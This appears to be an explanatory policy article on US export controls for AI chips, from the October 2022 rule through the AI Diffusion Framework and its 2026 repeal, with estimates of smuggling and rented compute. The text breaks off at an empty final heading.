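# US AI chip export controls as unilateral nonproliferation, from the October 2022 rule to the AI Diffusion Framework

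## What nonproliferation means, and how far the 2022 and 2023 chip controls fit

US export controls on AI chips restrict who outside the United States may buy the processors that train advanced artificial intelligence. An export control is a law that requires a government license to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. BIS issued the first broad rule, against China, in October 2022 and tightened it in October 2023. In January 2025 it set worldwide license requirements in the short-lived AI Diffusion Framework.

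Some supporters call this policy nonproliferation, which means preventing a dangerous capability from spreading to states or groups that lack it. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it is backed by a treaty, but the United States adopted the chip controls on its own, without one. The label affects how the results are judged, because nonproliferation succeeds if certain states or groups don't get the capability, while competition succeeds if the rival stays behind. The same rule can therefore do well by one measure and badly by the other.

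### Why chips

Training a large AI model takes more computing power, or compute, than general-purpose hardware can supply. For the purposes of the rules, an AI chip is a data-center processor fast enough to be controlled, such as Nvidia's H100. Developers link thousands of these chips together. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a military audience that advanced AI "requires large volumes of advanced chips" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

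Chips have to be physically shipped, whereas algorithms and data can be sent over the internet. In 2022, nearly all the best chips came from a short supply chain. US firms, above all Nvidia, designed them, and TSMC in Taiwan made them. Lenovo's product guide for the Nvidia H800, for example, lists a TSMC process. TSMC bought its machines mostly from American, Dutch and Japanese companies.

That concentration makes denial by so few governments conceivable. In *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report written for Congress, Casey (2023) states that controls generally work better and cost less when buyers cannot easily get the same goods elsewhere. But the United States did not control the whole supply chain. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said in an October 2022 interview that the agency had acted alone because it thought the matter urgent. Talks with the Netherlands and Japan were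 still going on, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra.

### Three arrangements under one name

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, binds only states that have agreed to it. Those without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers, including China, promise to work toward disarmament.

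Supplier lists involve no such consent from the buyer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement are groups of exporting governments. Wassenaar covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members agree on a list of sensitive items, and each government then licenses its own exports. This is already a form of supplier denial, which means refusing to sell a technology to chosen buyers without their agreement. But members choose items for the list based on what the items can do, not to hold back a particular country.

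Denial can also target particular countries. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies withheld technology from the communist states through the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which lasted from 1949 to 1994. They did not ask the Soviet Union to agree and gave it nothing in exchange.

The chip controls most resemble CoCom, except that one government imposes them instead of many. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama, described the break with recent practice in *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee* (2023). In the older system, he said, groups of governments agreed on "country-agnostic" controls, which mostly covered items with a fairly direct connection to weapons. He said the newer controls respond to strategic threats from specific countries,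 China and Russia.

In its first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security described the chip control as "unilateral" and promised to replace it if a multilateral regime adopted one. That was never very likely. The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, including Russia, and the historians Krige and Daniels (2023) point out in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* that the members' political differences severely limit what it can do.

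### The rule of October 2022

In late August 2022, BIS notified Nvidia and AMD that certain shipments to China now needed a license, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*, an alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The October 7 rule turned these company-specific requirements into general ones and added many others.

The October 2022 rule required a license to export a chip to China if the chip reached both of two limits. One limit was on speed, and a chip reached it if its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers reaches the limit exactly, since 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Chips can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying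 by the bit length adjusts for this.

The other limit was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) of interconnect, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, counting inputs and outputs together. Interconnect matters because a model spread over thousands of chips can train only as fast as the chips exchange results. BIS would review applications for chips over both limits under a "presumption of denial", meaning applicants could expect a refusal.

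A second set of provisions concerned chipmaking. BIS put certain manufacturing machines on its control list. It also required a license for any item under its jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knew that a Chinese factory would use it to develop or produce chips at a plant making advanced ones. The law firm Covington sets out the thresholds:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors
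- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at 18 nanometers or below
- NAND flash storage with 128 layers or more

The rule also restricted "US persons", a category that includes American companies, citizens and green-card holders anywhere in the world, and anyone physically in the United States. They needed a license to ship, service or help deliver items to such factories, even items with no legal connection to the United States. The statute lets BIS control people's conduct only for certain purposes, chiefly those involving weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. BIS therefore gave notice that helping China produce advanced chips "could involve" support for such weapons, and it required the license even when the US person could not tell what the chips were for. The rule's language about weapons of mass destruction was thus a legal basis for the restriction as well as a reason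 for it.

The last element, and the one the others depend on most, is the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. For example, a chip made in Taiwan can fall under the rule if it exceeds the limits and either is the direct product of listed software or technology under US jurisdiction or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of listed US technology. A seller who knows that such a chip is going to China needs a US license, even though the chip has never been in the United States.

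BIS wrote one version of this provision for advanced chips and another for goods going into Chinese supercomputers. A third, broader version covered 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties subject to special license requirements. These included supercomputing centers, universities and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Yitu. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts built on US technology come from factories outside the United States, which ordinary export controls would miss. Without the provision, the United States acting alone could have blocked only shipments from its own territory.

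### The H800 under two rules

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both limits, so a designer could avoid the restriction by keeping it below one of them. In November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia began selling the A800, a version of its older A100 with interconnect bandwidth cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, as reported in Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*. Nvidia then made the H800, a version of the H100 with a similar cut, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all used it.

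The plug-in card version of the H800 shows how this worked. Lenovo lists 400 GB/s over NVLink, Nvidia's own link between chips, and 128 GB/s over PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the server. The total is 528 GB/s, which is under 600 GB/s.

Lenovo lists a speed of 1,513 trillion 16-bit operations per second "with structural sparsity enabled". Sparsity skips some of the zeros in a calculation, which doubles the advertised speed. The later rule specifies that only the speed without sparsity counts, which is about 756 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 756 by 16 bits gives about 12,100, two and a half times the limit.

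| Test | H800 card | October 2022 limit | October 2023 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnect | 528 GB/s | 600 GB/s | none |
| Speed | about 12,100 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| License needed for China if | | the chip reaches both limits | the chip reaches the speed limit |
| Result | | no license under the chip limits | license, with presumption of denial |

Nvidia gave up very little speed on AI work to make the H800 comply with the 2022 rule. Its H100 datasheet lists 1,513 trillion operations per second for the card version, the same as for the H800 card. The H800 lost some interconnect bandwidth and nearly all of the chip's 64-bit arithmetic performance, which scientific simulation needs but AI training mostly does not. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) says the link in the larger server version fell from 900 to 400 GB/s "for regulatory compliance".

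The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route a year later. In its second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS acknowledged that some chips outside the first rule "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule dropped the interconnect test, according to a summary in the National Law Review. It kept essentially the same speed measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), and a TPP of 4,800 or more was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. Selling the unchanged H800 to China therefore required a license, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. Lenovo had withdrawn the H800 by October 31, 2023, before the rule took effect on November 17.

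With only a TPP threshold, a buyer could have avoided the rule by ordering more, smaller chips that each stayed under 4,800. BIS therefore added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. If a maker splits a design with a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 800 square millimeters into three equal chips, each has a TPP of only 2,000, but the density stays at 7.5. The 2023 rule covers any data-center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so all three chips need a license. For a band of weaker data-center chips, BIS asked only for advance notice before a shipment to China, and the government had 25 days to object.

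Nvidia again designed chips to fit the limits. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* described Nvidia's next models for China, the H20, L20 and L2, as "perfectly straddling the line" on peak performance and density. Under a numerical threshold, the seller knows exactly what it may still sell, and BIS has to keep guessing which numbers matter for training.

The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to many other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to companies based elsewhere whose headquarters or parent company was in China. BIS had seen reports of Chinese firms buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. For most of the added countries, however, BIS adopted a presumption of approval.

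### The reasons officials gave

In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press statement published with the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China used these chips to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. Estevez described the aim as keeping sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services".

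The rule covered all of China rather than only certain users. BIS explained that, under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government works to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defense industry, so exporters have trouble telling which of the two their goods will end up in.

The nuclear part of the case for the controls fits the word "nonproliferation" imperfectly, because China has had nuclear weapons since 1964. BIS cited Chinese supercomputers that it believed had a role in nuclear explosive work, and an intelligence assessment that China meant to at least double its stockpile within a decade. Arms control specialists call the growth of an existing arsenal vertical proliferation. Slowing that growth may be a good aim, but it is different from preventing a state without nuclear weapons from acquiring them.

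Three weeks before the rule, Sullivan (2022) had given a different kind of reason in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also said the sanctions on Russia had proved that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for harming adversaries as well as a preventive tool.

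The rule's design is well suited to maintaining a lead, because a lead is relative. BIS set the performance limit at 4,800 in 2022 and kept it there in 2023. The server version of the H100 already scored about 15,800, according to NVIDIA's datasheet. If the limit stays fixed while new chips get faster, the gap between what Americans may buy and what Chinese firms may import grows every year without any new decision. Under the old sliding scale, the limit would have risen as the frontier advanced, while staying behind it.

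### A break with nonproliferation, or a return to something older

Velliet (2025), in *From nonproliferation to strategic competition*, draws on legal texts, speeches and interviews to argue that American officials moved away from treating export controls mainly as a tool of law enforcement and nonproliferation, as they had after the Cold War. They came to see and use the controls as a strategic instrument against China, as they tied economic and security interests more closely together and broadened what counted as national security.

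Kim and Shaw (2024), in *Strategic Trade Controls as a Foreign Policy Tool in Strategic Competition*, start from UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. They see states turning from that shared goal toward their own security and foreign policy objectives, and ask how this affects the universality of nonproliferation. The concern seems reasonable, because a government asked to enforce controls against terrorists may cooperate less readily if it suspects that the same controls serve one country's rivalry with another.

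Krige and Daniels dispute that the controls are new. They write that many features of the present system go back to the 1940s, and that since the 1970s its main goal had been to keep the United States at least one technological generation ahead in militarily significant goods. Alarm over Japan's chip industry in the 1980s then tied economic strength to national security. The quarrels with allies also have precedents. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration tried to force British, French and West German firms to break contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline, but eventually backed down. A 1984 memo at the British computer maker ICL complained of "technological imperialism".

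The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Velliet measures the change from the 1990s and Krige and Daniels measure it from the 1940s. If both are right, the decades of country-neutral controls were the exception. The Cold War precedents make the chip controls less new, but they don't show that the controls are nonproliferation, because CoCom was a means of economic containment. Krige and Daniels themselves think the Biden policy "pushes this philosophy to its limits", because it tries to make the technological gap as wide as possible.

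The nonproliferation label is hardest to defend given how widely China already used AI in 2022. Krige and Daniels call the country already a leader in the use of AI, including in smart cities, self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and the surveillance of the Uighur minority. Several of the 28 organisations singled out in the rule were established AI companies. If the capability in question is artificial intelligence as such, it had reached China long before the rule, so the controls could not have prevented its spread there.

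Two narrower capabilities fit the idea of nonproliferation better. One is the ability to train frontier models, the most advanced at any given time. In 2023 BIS named such models as a separate concern, and listed cyber attacks, automatic target recognition and better weapon design among their possible uses. A state could be strong in facial recognition and still be unable to train them. But the rule does not define a dangerous model. Its thresholds apply to chips, and what counts as a frontier model keeps changing, so nobody can say at what point the capability would have spread.

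The other is the ability to make advanced chips. BIS wrote in 2022 that China's ability to produce them "indigenously" would be contrary to US interests, and it imposed the controls on tools and on US persons to prevent this. These controls are the part of the 2022 rule closest to the ordinary meaning of nonproliferation, because the United States was withholding the means of production from a state that largely lacked them, much as nuclear suppliers restrict exports of uranium enrichment equipment.

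Even so, the rule kept that ability from one country and left others free to acquire it. The 2023 license requirement for chips covered more countries, but BIS would normally approve licenses for most of those it added, so the requirement served mainly to stop resale to China. The Diffusion Framework was BIS's first attempt to govern how much AI computing power the rest of the world could acquire.

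## The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 and its repeal

BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the Diffusion Framework) on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. The rule required a license to send an AI chip to any country unless an exception applied.

### Who could buy how much

The Framework (BIS 2025) exempted buyers in 18 places and set no limit on what they could buy: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and 11 other European countries. A buyer and any parent company also had to be headquartered in one of these places or in the United States. The buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to anyone outside this group of places without permission. The list excluded Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, as well as India, Israel,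 Singapore and Switzerland.

Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced the strictest rules. BIS kept its presumption of denial for them and for companies headquartered there, wherever those companies operated.

Every other country got a cap of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. At about 15,800 TPP for each H100, the cap works out as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

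BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its cap and refuse licenses after that. The cap covered total exports over three years, excluding chips exported before 2025. It was the same for every country, so India could receive no more under these licenses than Malta. Because BIS set the cap in processing performance, a country that chose chips with twice the performance could get only half as many.

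A buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 H100s

These small orders did not count toward the country's cap. BIS treated the ultimate parent company as the buyer, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were below this limit of 1,700 chips. Still, a cluster of that size is not much smaller than the one DeepSeek used to train V3.

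### Larger allowances for data center operators

Companies that build very large data centers could apply for a standing authorization instead of separate licenses. There were two kinds.

Operators from the United States and the 18 exempt places could get a universal authorization to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in those places and could put no more than 7 percent in any other country. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put the equivalent of 70,000 in Malaysia. That was more than Malaysia's entire cap, but it would not have counted toward the cap.

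Operators from other non-embargoed countries could get a national authorization for one country at a time. Their allowance grew each quarter until 2027.

| Allowance | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country whose government gives assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
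| One national operator in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

In return, operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for commercial cloud services, and have an outside assessor certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military could enter the data center only with an escort. Operators could not depend on AI chips from Chinese makers, had to report their chips by facility twice a year, and had to open their records to on-site review. National operators also had to give BIS a list of their customers and show that they could prove the chips had stayed in the country, for example by measuring how long a signal takes to reach a nearby secure server.

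### The control on model weights

The Framework also restricted model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. In *The Parting Blow*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff called these restrictions the "first-ever export controls" on AI models.

The control applied to closed (unpublished) model weights if training had taken at least 10^26 operations (BIS, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework*, 2025). BIS would presume denial of licenses for users headquartered outside the exempt group. American and allied companies could still send their own weights to their own secure data centers in most countries. The control also covered models trained abroad if the developer had used chips made with US technology.

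BIS did not control published model weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than a developer would need to match the best published model. This threshold would have risen as open models improved, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened the American control by releasing a strong model.

An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, an assumed but realistic rate for training, 50,000 of them would reach this threshold of 10^26 operations in roughly two months, while 1,700 would take almost five years. The country cap alone would therefore not have stopped a determined government from training a model at the initial threshold, if it had put all its chips in one cluster. But the cap would have made it hard to keep up as the leading developers moved to much larger clusters. The more direct barrier was that authorized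 operators needed permission from BIS to train controlled models outside the exempt group.

### The reasons given, and how far they are nonproliferation

In the preamble to its rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS relied on assessments by two other agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had found that AI models could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, and could support powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The Department of Homeland Security had concluded that AI might lower the barriers to such weapons "for both state and non-state actors". BIS gave the example of a model, trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, that provides a non-expert with protocols and helps troubleshoot them.

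This reasoning is much closer to classical nonproliferation than the reasoning behind the China rules. The danger lies in the capability, and it matters little which country the user is in or whether the user is a state or a terrorist group. BIS wrote in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that it wanted to reduce the risks of "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and the largest clusters. The methods also resembled those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since operators had to accept physical security, accounting and inspection in exchange for supplies.

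The comparison with the treaty fails because the countries under the cap, unlike the treaty's members, had not agreed to their restrictions. A government could negotiate for a higher cap, but the lower one applied without its agreement. The United States accepted no limit on its own AI development.

The control on model weights also didn't match the danger BIS described. A non-expert with a question about pathogens could still use a controlled model over the internet if an authorized operator allowed it, or download published weights. The control makes more sense as protection against theft, because a company that hosts a model can watch for misuse and refuse requests, but can't do this for a copy someone else holds.

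The older aim of keeping a US lead remained. BIS quoted the export control statute on the need for the United States to "maintain its leadership" in technology, and the White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails".

### Control, diffusion or leverage

Shortly before the Framework came out, an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, sorted the American debate into three strategies. It drew on dozens of interviews with companies, officials and academics.

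Supporters of *control* want to keep frontier AI within a small group of close allies. They tend to expect transformative systems within a few years, so even a short delay for everyone else seems worthwhile to them. They worry that a host government could steal model weights from a data center on its soil, or seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Some also argue that the United States and China already have reasons to cut corners as they race each other, and that a race among four or five powers would leave even less time for testing.

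Supporters of *diffusion* want American technology to spread as fast as possible. Many think AI resembles electricity more than the atomic bomb and will take decades to spread through economies and armies, so using it widely brings more advantage than being first to a breakthrough. They also point to US controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign competitors grow.

Supporters of *leverage* treat access to chips as something to bargain with. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would ask only for AI safety and security measures in return. Others would ask countries to distance themselves from Huawei, vote with the United States at the United Nations or grant military basing rights.

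The Carnegie Endowment article placed the Biden administration nearest to leverage. The finished Framework fits that description for the middle group of countries, where a government could double its cap by aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with Washington's. But the Framework was a policy of control for frontier training and closed weights, and close to diffusion for allies and small orders. This combination makes sense if the danger lies mainly in the largest clusters and the best models. It appeals much less to someone who thinks AI will spread like electricity, because the caps would then restrict ordinary commerce for little gain in security.

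### Objections and replies

Nvidia "strongly opposed" the Framework, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The Carnegie article set out the industry's argument that the Framework would cost American companies billions of dollars in sales and give foreign buyers a reason to build up other suppliers. China would willingly help them do so. Saudi Arabia, already under restrictions, had recently invested $400 million in the Chinese AI company Zhipu.

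Supporters of control usually replied that no other supplier was ready. China could not make enough advanced chips for itself and was unlikely to export many. This was a strong argument in early 2025, but it would not hold indefinitely, because a cap that drives buyers to look elsewhere also helps other suppliers develop.

The ranking itself offended the capped countries. One industry source told the Carnegie author that country caps would work as a "trustometer", a public measure of how far Washington trusted each government. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports protests from US partners and allies as well as from industry. The Trump administration later took up the complaint, saying the Framework would have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

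The White House had defended the Framework as generous. Small buyers would get their chips faster than before, and a trusted national company could buy up to 320,000 over two years. Fixed terms could also avoid the delays of case-by-case bargaining. Microsoft had complained about long waits for licenses for its project with the Emirati company G42, even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment. But American operators would own many of the extra chips, which would have done little to satisfy a government that wanted its own computing power.

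### Eighteen months on the books

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Framework. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS promised to publish a formal rescission and, later, a replacement. BIS called the Framework "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, and said the new rule would be much simpler.

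Neither came for a year and a half. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would again have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

In the meantime the Framework was still law. After a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, considered whether Commerce's announcement was itself a rule. Commerce argued that the announcement was only a first step toward repeal. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO found that it was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress, because Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the Framework against anyone. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the Framework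 remained in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case.

When BIS wrote the Framework, it revised the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies operating abroad and left out the fastest chips, apparently because the worldwide requirement would cover them. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, sellers could wonder whether they still needed a license to sell those chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia.

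BIS answered on May 31, 2026, with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which stated that such sales needed a license and traced the requirement to 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) described this as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was harsher, writing that Commerce had "partially suspended controls" on sales to Chinese firms when it cancelled enforcement (FDD, 2026). This criticism concerns how the administration dropped the Framework, and even opponents of the country caps could share it.

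### The rule of November 2026

BIS formally repealed the Framework in an interim final rule that it released in mid-November 2026 and that took effect on November 19. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). The rule removes most of the Framework, including the control on model weights, and replaces the worldwide license requirement with the earlier ones. The Framework was the Biden administration's most ambitious attempt at AI nonproliferation, but according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it "has never been enforced".

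Morrison Foerster identifies two parts of the framework that survived its repeal. One is an exception that lets companies ship chips between factories and warehouses during production without a license. The other is the extension of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to all destinations, although not every destination requires a license.

The new rule adds a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher risk of diversion there, meaning the transfer of legally exported chips to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. American companies operating in the five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Framework had also capped these countries, but as part of a general limit on computing power outside the exempt group. Under the new rule, BIS is again concerned that chips will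 reach China.

The other main addition deals with remote access, which means renting time on chips in another country's data center instead of importing them. A seller needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is less than half of what the Framework would have let a small buyer import each year without a license. The limit applies to a single data center or to several linked ones, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's work among linked sites. It also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them out above the limit.

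BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips, which an operator may find hard to check. The rule gives data centers already serving Chinese companies above the limit 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

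## Smuggling, rented compute and DeepSeek

The November 2026 rule was a response to two ways around the chip controls, smuggling chips into China and renting them in other countries. Chinese companies had been using both for years by then. If enough chips get through, the controls mostly raise the price of computing power in China without limiting what its companies can build.

### Estimates of smuggling

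In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

Its researchers multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise, and the Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors. If 75 dealers sell 1,600 chips each, the total is 120,000. The range is wide mainly because sales per dealer are uncertain. Many sellers had a few dozen chips a month, while one described a single order of 2,000.

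Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, extended the count to the end of 2025 in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It converted every chip into H100-equivalents based on the chip's speed on 8-bit numbers, so one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as about two and a half H100s. As well as counting dealers, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents.

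Epoch AI then lowered that figure to account for allegations that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived, and raised it to account for smuggling that nobody had noticed. The second adjustment matters far more. It assumed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80 percent. This method gave 530,000 H100-equivalents and the dealer method gave 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

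The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The agreement between the estimates is less reassuring because ChinaTalk projected its figure from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI modelled its dealer method on the same work. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for about nine tenths of the alleged diversions in Epoch AI's count.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. A gap this large in servers, through a country that prosecutors often name as a transit point, fits large-scale smuggling better than clerical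 error, though customs records can disagree for innocent reasons.

### What prosecutors have alleged

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. According to the indictment, the defendants directed orders through a company that could not have stored or used so many servers, and brokers sent most of them on to China. Prosecutors say $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025.

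One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). The plea makes it much harder to dismiss the scheme as a misunderstanding, but it does not show how many of the servers reached China.

A much smaller case, against Hao Global, also ended in a plea deal. It concerned 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. In October 2026 the authorities arrested the head of a California technology company over an alleged $300 million in servers. Prosecutors say the suspect used false paperwork to route the servers through Malaysia and Singapore (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

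Prosecution usually comes too late to stop the shipments. In the Super Micro case, the charges came almost a year after the shipments of spring 2025. Prosecution can still deter other suppliers, and Epoch AI thinks the recent cases may have reduced smuggling.

Some routes begin with a sale inside the United States. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the country had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The first sale, to a company in the United States, is not an export even if its parent is foreign, so BIS has no license application to review at that point.

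### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia's inspections had found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the remaining 50,000 or so are suspected to have gone to China.

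The US Justice Department has opened a criminal inquiry, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 (Stanciuc 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Singapore police are investigating possible breaches of local law. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so a case there would have to rest on something like fraud.

In late November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the rule cites a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diversion, but does not say that any has occurred.

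Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said on November 15 that it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), the company also says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its processors. Until someone publishes a full count, the missing chips are a discrepancy between two inventories. Epoch AI treated them that way, giving the case much less weight than the Super Micro indictment and allowing that none of the chips may have reached China.

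### Renting instead of importing

A Chinese company can rent access to restricted chips instead of smuggling them. TechSpot explained that US rules did not stop non-Chinese operators in permitted countries from buying the chips and selling access to them.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) collects examples from before the November 2026 rule, all of them legal. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

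Tan says that 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one, which is true of the largest models of 2026. But if these chips are about as fast as B200s, the cluster has the computing power of more than 5,000 H100s, considerably more than DeepSeek used for V3.

The reported training by Alibaba and ByteDance suggests that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data between countries. The chips in a training run mainly need fast links to one another, and a cluster in a single building has those wherever its customer is.

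The United States keeps some control over rented chips. It can make operators cut off a customer, as the November 2026 rule tries to do, but it cannot recover a smuggled server from Shenzhen. Tan adds that American intelligence agencies may learn something from Chinese use of US cloud services. During the rental, though, the customer can train the same models it could if it owned the chips, and it keeps the models afterwards.

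### How much got through

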